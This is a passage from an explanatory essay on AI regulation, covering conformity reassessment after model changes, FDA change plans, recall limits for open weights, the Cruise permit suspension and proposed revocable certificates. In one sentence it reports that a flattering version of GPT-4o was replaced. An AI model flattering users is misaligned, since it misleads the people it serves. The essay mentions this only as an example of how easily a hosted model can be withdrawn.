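The EU AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use of AI. It requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

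The retrained version needs no new assessment if the provider planned the retraining and the original assessment covered it, even if it is the biggest technical change. The filter probably does need one if it was unplanned and makes the system miss urgent cases, although it is a small piece of software.

The new instructions are a harder case because nobody knows without testing whether asking fewer questions makes the system less accurate. In the passages Ferrario quotes from the Act, the definition in Article 3 covers a change by which compliance "is affected", while Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory introduction, covers one that "may affect" it. The recital's wording is safer for patients, but almost any change to a language model may affect its accuracy, so a strict reading could require a new assessment every week.

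The hospital may also change the system. In a similar example by Ferrario, the provider retrains a triage system overnight while the hospital's engineers modify it without the provider's oversight. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A hospital may not expect this when it edits some instructions.

In the United States, a company can ask the FDA to approve certain changes to a medical device in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

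If the FDA regulated the triage system as a device, a plan might allow monthly retraining. Each new version might have to recognise at least 95% of urgent cases in a fixed test and do no worse than the old one for elderly patients. It could go into use as soon as it passed.

The filter and the new instructions would need a new submission if they were outside the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company couldn't avoid this by writing "we may revise the instructions" in its plan, because the FDA expects the plan to describe specific changes that the company can test.

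A badly written plan could let performance decline slowly. If it allows the share of urgent cases recognised to fall by half a percentage point with each version, a system that starts at 95% could drop to 89% after 12 monthly updates, with every update passing. The plan should therefore compare each version with the one that the FDA originally authorised.

Ferrario proposes a more general test for whether an AI system remains the same over time. The system must keep the same function, the same set of requirements that define when it works properly, and the same overall score on those requirements.

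By this test, the filter makes the triage system a different system if missing the overdose patients lowers its score. The instructions and the retraining don't, as long as the requirements and the score stay the same. Taken literally, the test also means that an update that improved the score would create a different system. Two measurements of the same system rarely agree exactly, so a certification body would need to decide how large a difference matters.

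Ferrario thinks the rule on substantial modifications deals with changes over time. The gap mentioned earlier matters if different versions are in use at the same time. Suppose 12 hospitals use the triage system, and six of them have the retrained version. If the old version fails at one hospital, an authority has to decide whether to act at all 12. This kind of decision is easier under ENERGY STAR because certification bodies record which models belong to the same family. An AI certificate could likewise list the versions that rely on the same evidence.

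### What withdrawal can reach

Withdrawing a certificate doesn't turn anything off. If the company stops supplying the product as well, the effect depends on how people use it.

| Form of the AI system | What the company can do | What may remain in use |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Turn it off or restore an earlier version | Copies that other companies run on their own servers |
| AI inside a device | Send an update, disable the AI or recall the device | Devices that are offline or can't receive updates |
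| Open weights | Remove the official download and warn users | Every copy that people have already downloaded |

Hosted models are the easiest to withdraw. OpenAI, for example, replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But restoring an earlier version also restores its faults, including any security holes that the update closed. If the triage provider removes the retrained version, it should check that the old one is still safe for current patients. The hospitals should also plan and practise working without the system.

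A company can often repair a device with a software update, as Waymo did when it recalled its cars over their behavior around school buses. Disabling the AI may be enough if the device works without it. A scanner can still take images after its maker turns off the software that interprets them, but a driverless car can't carry passengers without its driving software.

Nobody can reliably recall open weights. The developer can remove them from its website and ask other sites to do the same, but people may already have copied and modified them. A service that uses the model can still be shut down, and authorities can act against the company offering it. It therefore makes more sense to certify a particular service than the weights alone.

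### Powers of European authorities

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a market surveillance authority will be able to order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system. Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must first evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules, the company gets at most 15 working days to act.

If the company doesn't act in time, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It must inform the European Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object. Article 82 also lets authorities require action on a system that follows the rules but is still dangerous. This power is useful for AI because the rules may not cover a new kind of failure.

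In the Act, withdrawal means preventing further supply, while recall covers systems that organisations already have. A recall can mean disabling the system, so it works for software that nobody can physically return. The Commission has its own power under Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models. None of these powers can remove open weights from computers that the authorities don't know about.

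Notified bodies can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificates they issued, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. If a provider assessed its own system, there is no certificate to withdraw, and any action depends on the authorities.

### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

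On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It cited safety and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because the video Cruise first showed officials ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but that connection problems had interfered in some meetings and staff had failed to point out the dragging.

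The suspension had no end date. The DMV gave Cruise the steps to apply to get its permits back, and said it would not approve an application until Cruise had met the requirements to the department's satisfaction. Cruise could still test its cars in California with a safety driver. This restriction was sensible because it reduced the danger while letting Cruise collect evidence that it had fixed the problem.

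Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States within days. In November it recalled 950 cars for a software update to change how they responded after a crash. The update couldn't show that the company would be open with regulators in future. Cruise never got the driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV could act within about three weeks because Cruise needed its permission to operate and because one serious crash was enough to justify a suspension, without an estimate of how often the cars would drag someone. An AI scheme could define a few events that lead to immediate suspension and decide in advance what limited use it would allow during an investigation.

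### Approval before release or monitoring afterwards

Hardly anyone thinks a single test before release is enough for AI. People disagree about whether monitoring should be added to a full approval, or whether a company that agrees to close monitoring should be able to release its system with less evidence.

**Staged authorisation.** The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare favours a version of the second approach. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, set up the Commission in 2025. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the Commission's proposal, published on 10 September, for authorisations similar to a learner driver's "L-plates". Hospitals would first use a new AI model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and the model would get fuller authorisation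 once it had proved safe in practice.

The Commission argues that it will become "more difficult and impractical to identify and assure changes" before release, as quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It wants the MHRA to be able to authorise planned changes in advance and to have stronger enforcement powers, including fines. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

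The main difficulty is that a supervised trial may be too small and too favourable. If 20,000 patients use a system without a serious failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one failure in 6,700. If two million patients then use it each year, it could still seriously harm about 300 of them. The first hospitals to use the system would also have to show that they are ready for AI, so their staff may catch mistakes that staff elsewhere would miss. The MHRA could reduce this problem by expanding use gradually and including less prepared hospitals before granting full authorisation.

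In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued for FDA-style oversight of advanced AI models. Developers would have to show a regulator that a model was safe enough before release, and checks would continue afterwards. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the most information. But a general-purpose model has so many uses that no safety test for it is comparable to a drug trial, which tests a particular treatment for a particular illness. Slow approval could also delay an update that fixes a dangerous fault.

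The AI Now Institute, an American research group, also draws on the FDA in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It emphasises the regulator's leverage before a product goes on sale, since removing a product is much harder once people depend on it. The Cruise case supports this argument, because the DMV could stop the cars quickly by suspending a permit the company already needed.

Requiring approval doesn't guarantee good evidence. The FDA clears most AI devices as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, often without a new clinical trial. An AI regulator could likewise approve systems on weak evidence, and the approval might make people trust those systems too much.

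The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank that favours market-based health policy, supports targeted surveillance of medical AI rather than monitoring every product in the same way. Monitoring takes money and staff time, and small hospitals have little of either. It seems reasonable to spend more on monitoring stroke-detection software than appointment-scheduling software.

A regulator has to know where the risks are before it can target them. Software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care underestimated how ill Black patients were, but a regulator might have given it low priority because it didn't diagnose anyone. Checking a small random sample of the systems a regulator doesn't target, as ENERGY STAR does with products, could reveal such cases.

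Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a revocable digital certificate for each use of an AI system in a particular setting, such as one hospital's triage service. An assessor would score the service from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. It would have to reach the threshold on all five, so high accuracy couldn't make up for poor human control.

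The certificate would have an expiry date, and software could check at any time whether it was still valid. The authority could suspend or revoke it because of a serious incident, inaccurate evidence, a change outside the approved scope or a stricter threshold. A hospital's software could stop using a system as soon as the authority revoked its certificate, which would be an improvement on a printed label. Insurers could refuse to cover a system without a valid certificate.

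Saparning's design is much weaker at showing whether the evidence is true. It stores a hash of each document, and Saparning says a mismatch would expose a fake audit. But a report that was false from the start, like those from the laboratory in Dongguan, would have a valid hash.

Saparning would also suspend a system automatically if its score fell too low. If 100 hospitals each had one certified system, and a monthly check wrongly failed 1% of them, there would be about 12 unnecessary suspensions a year, some of them in emergency departments. For systems like these, it would be safer for a low score to trigger human review of every output while somebody checks whether the score is correct.
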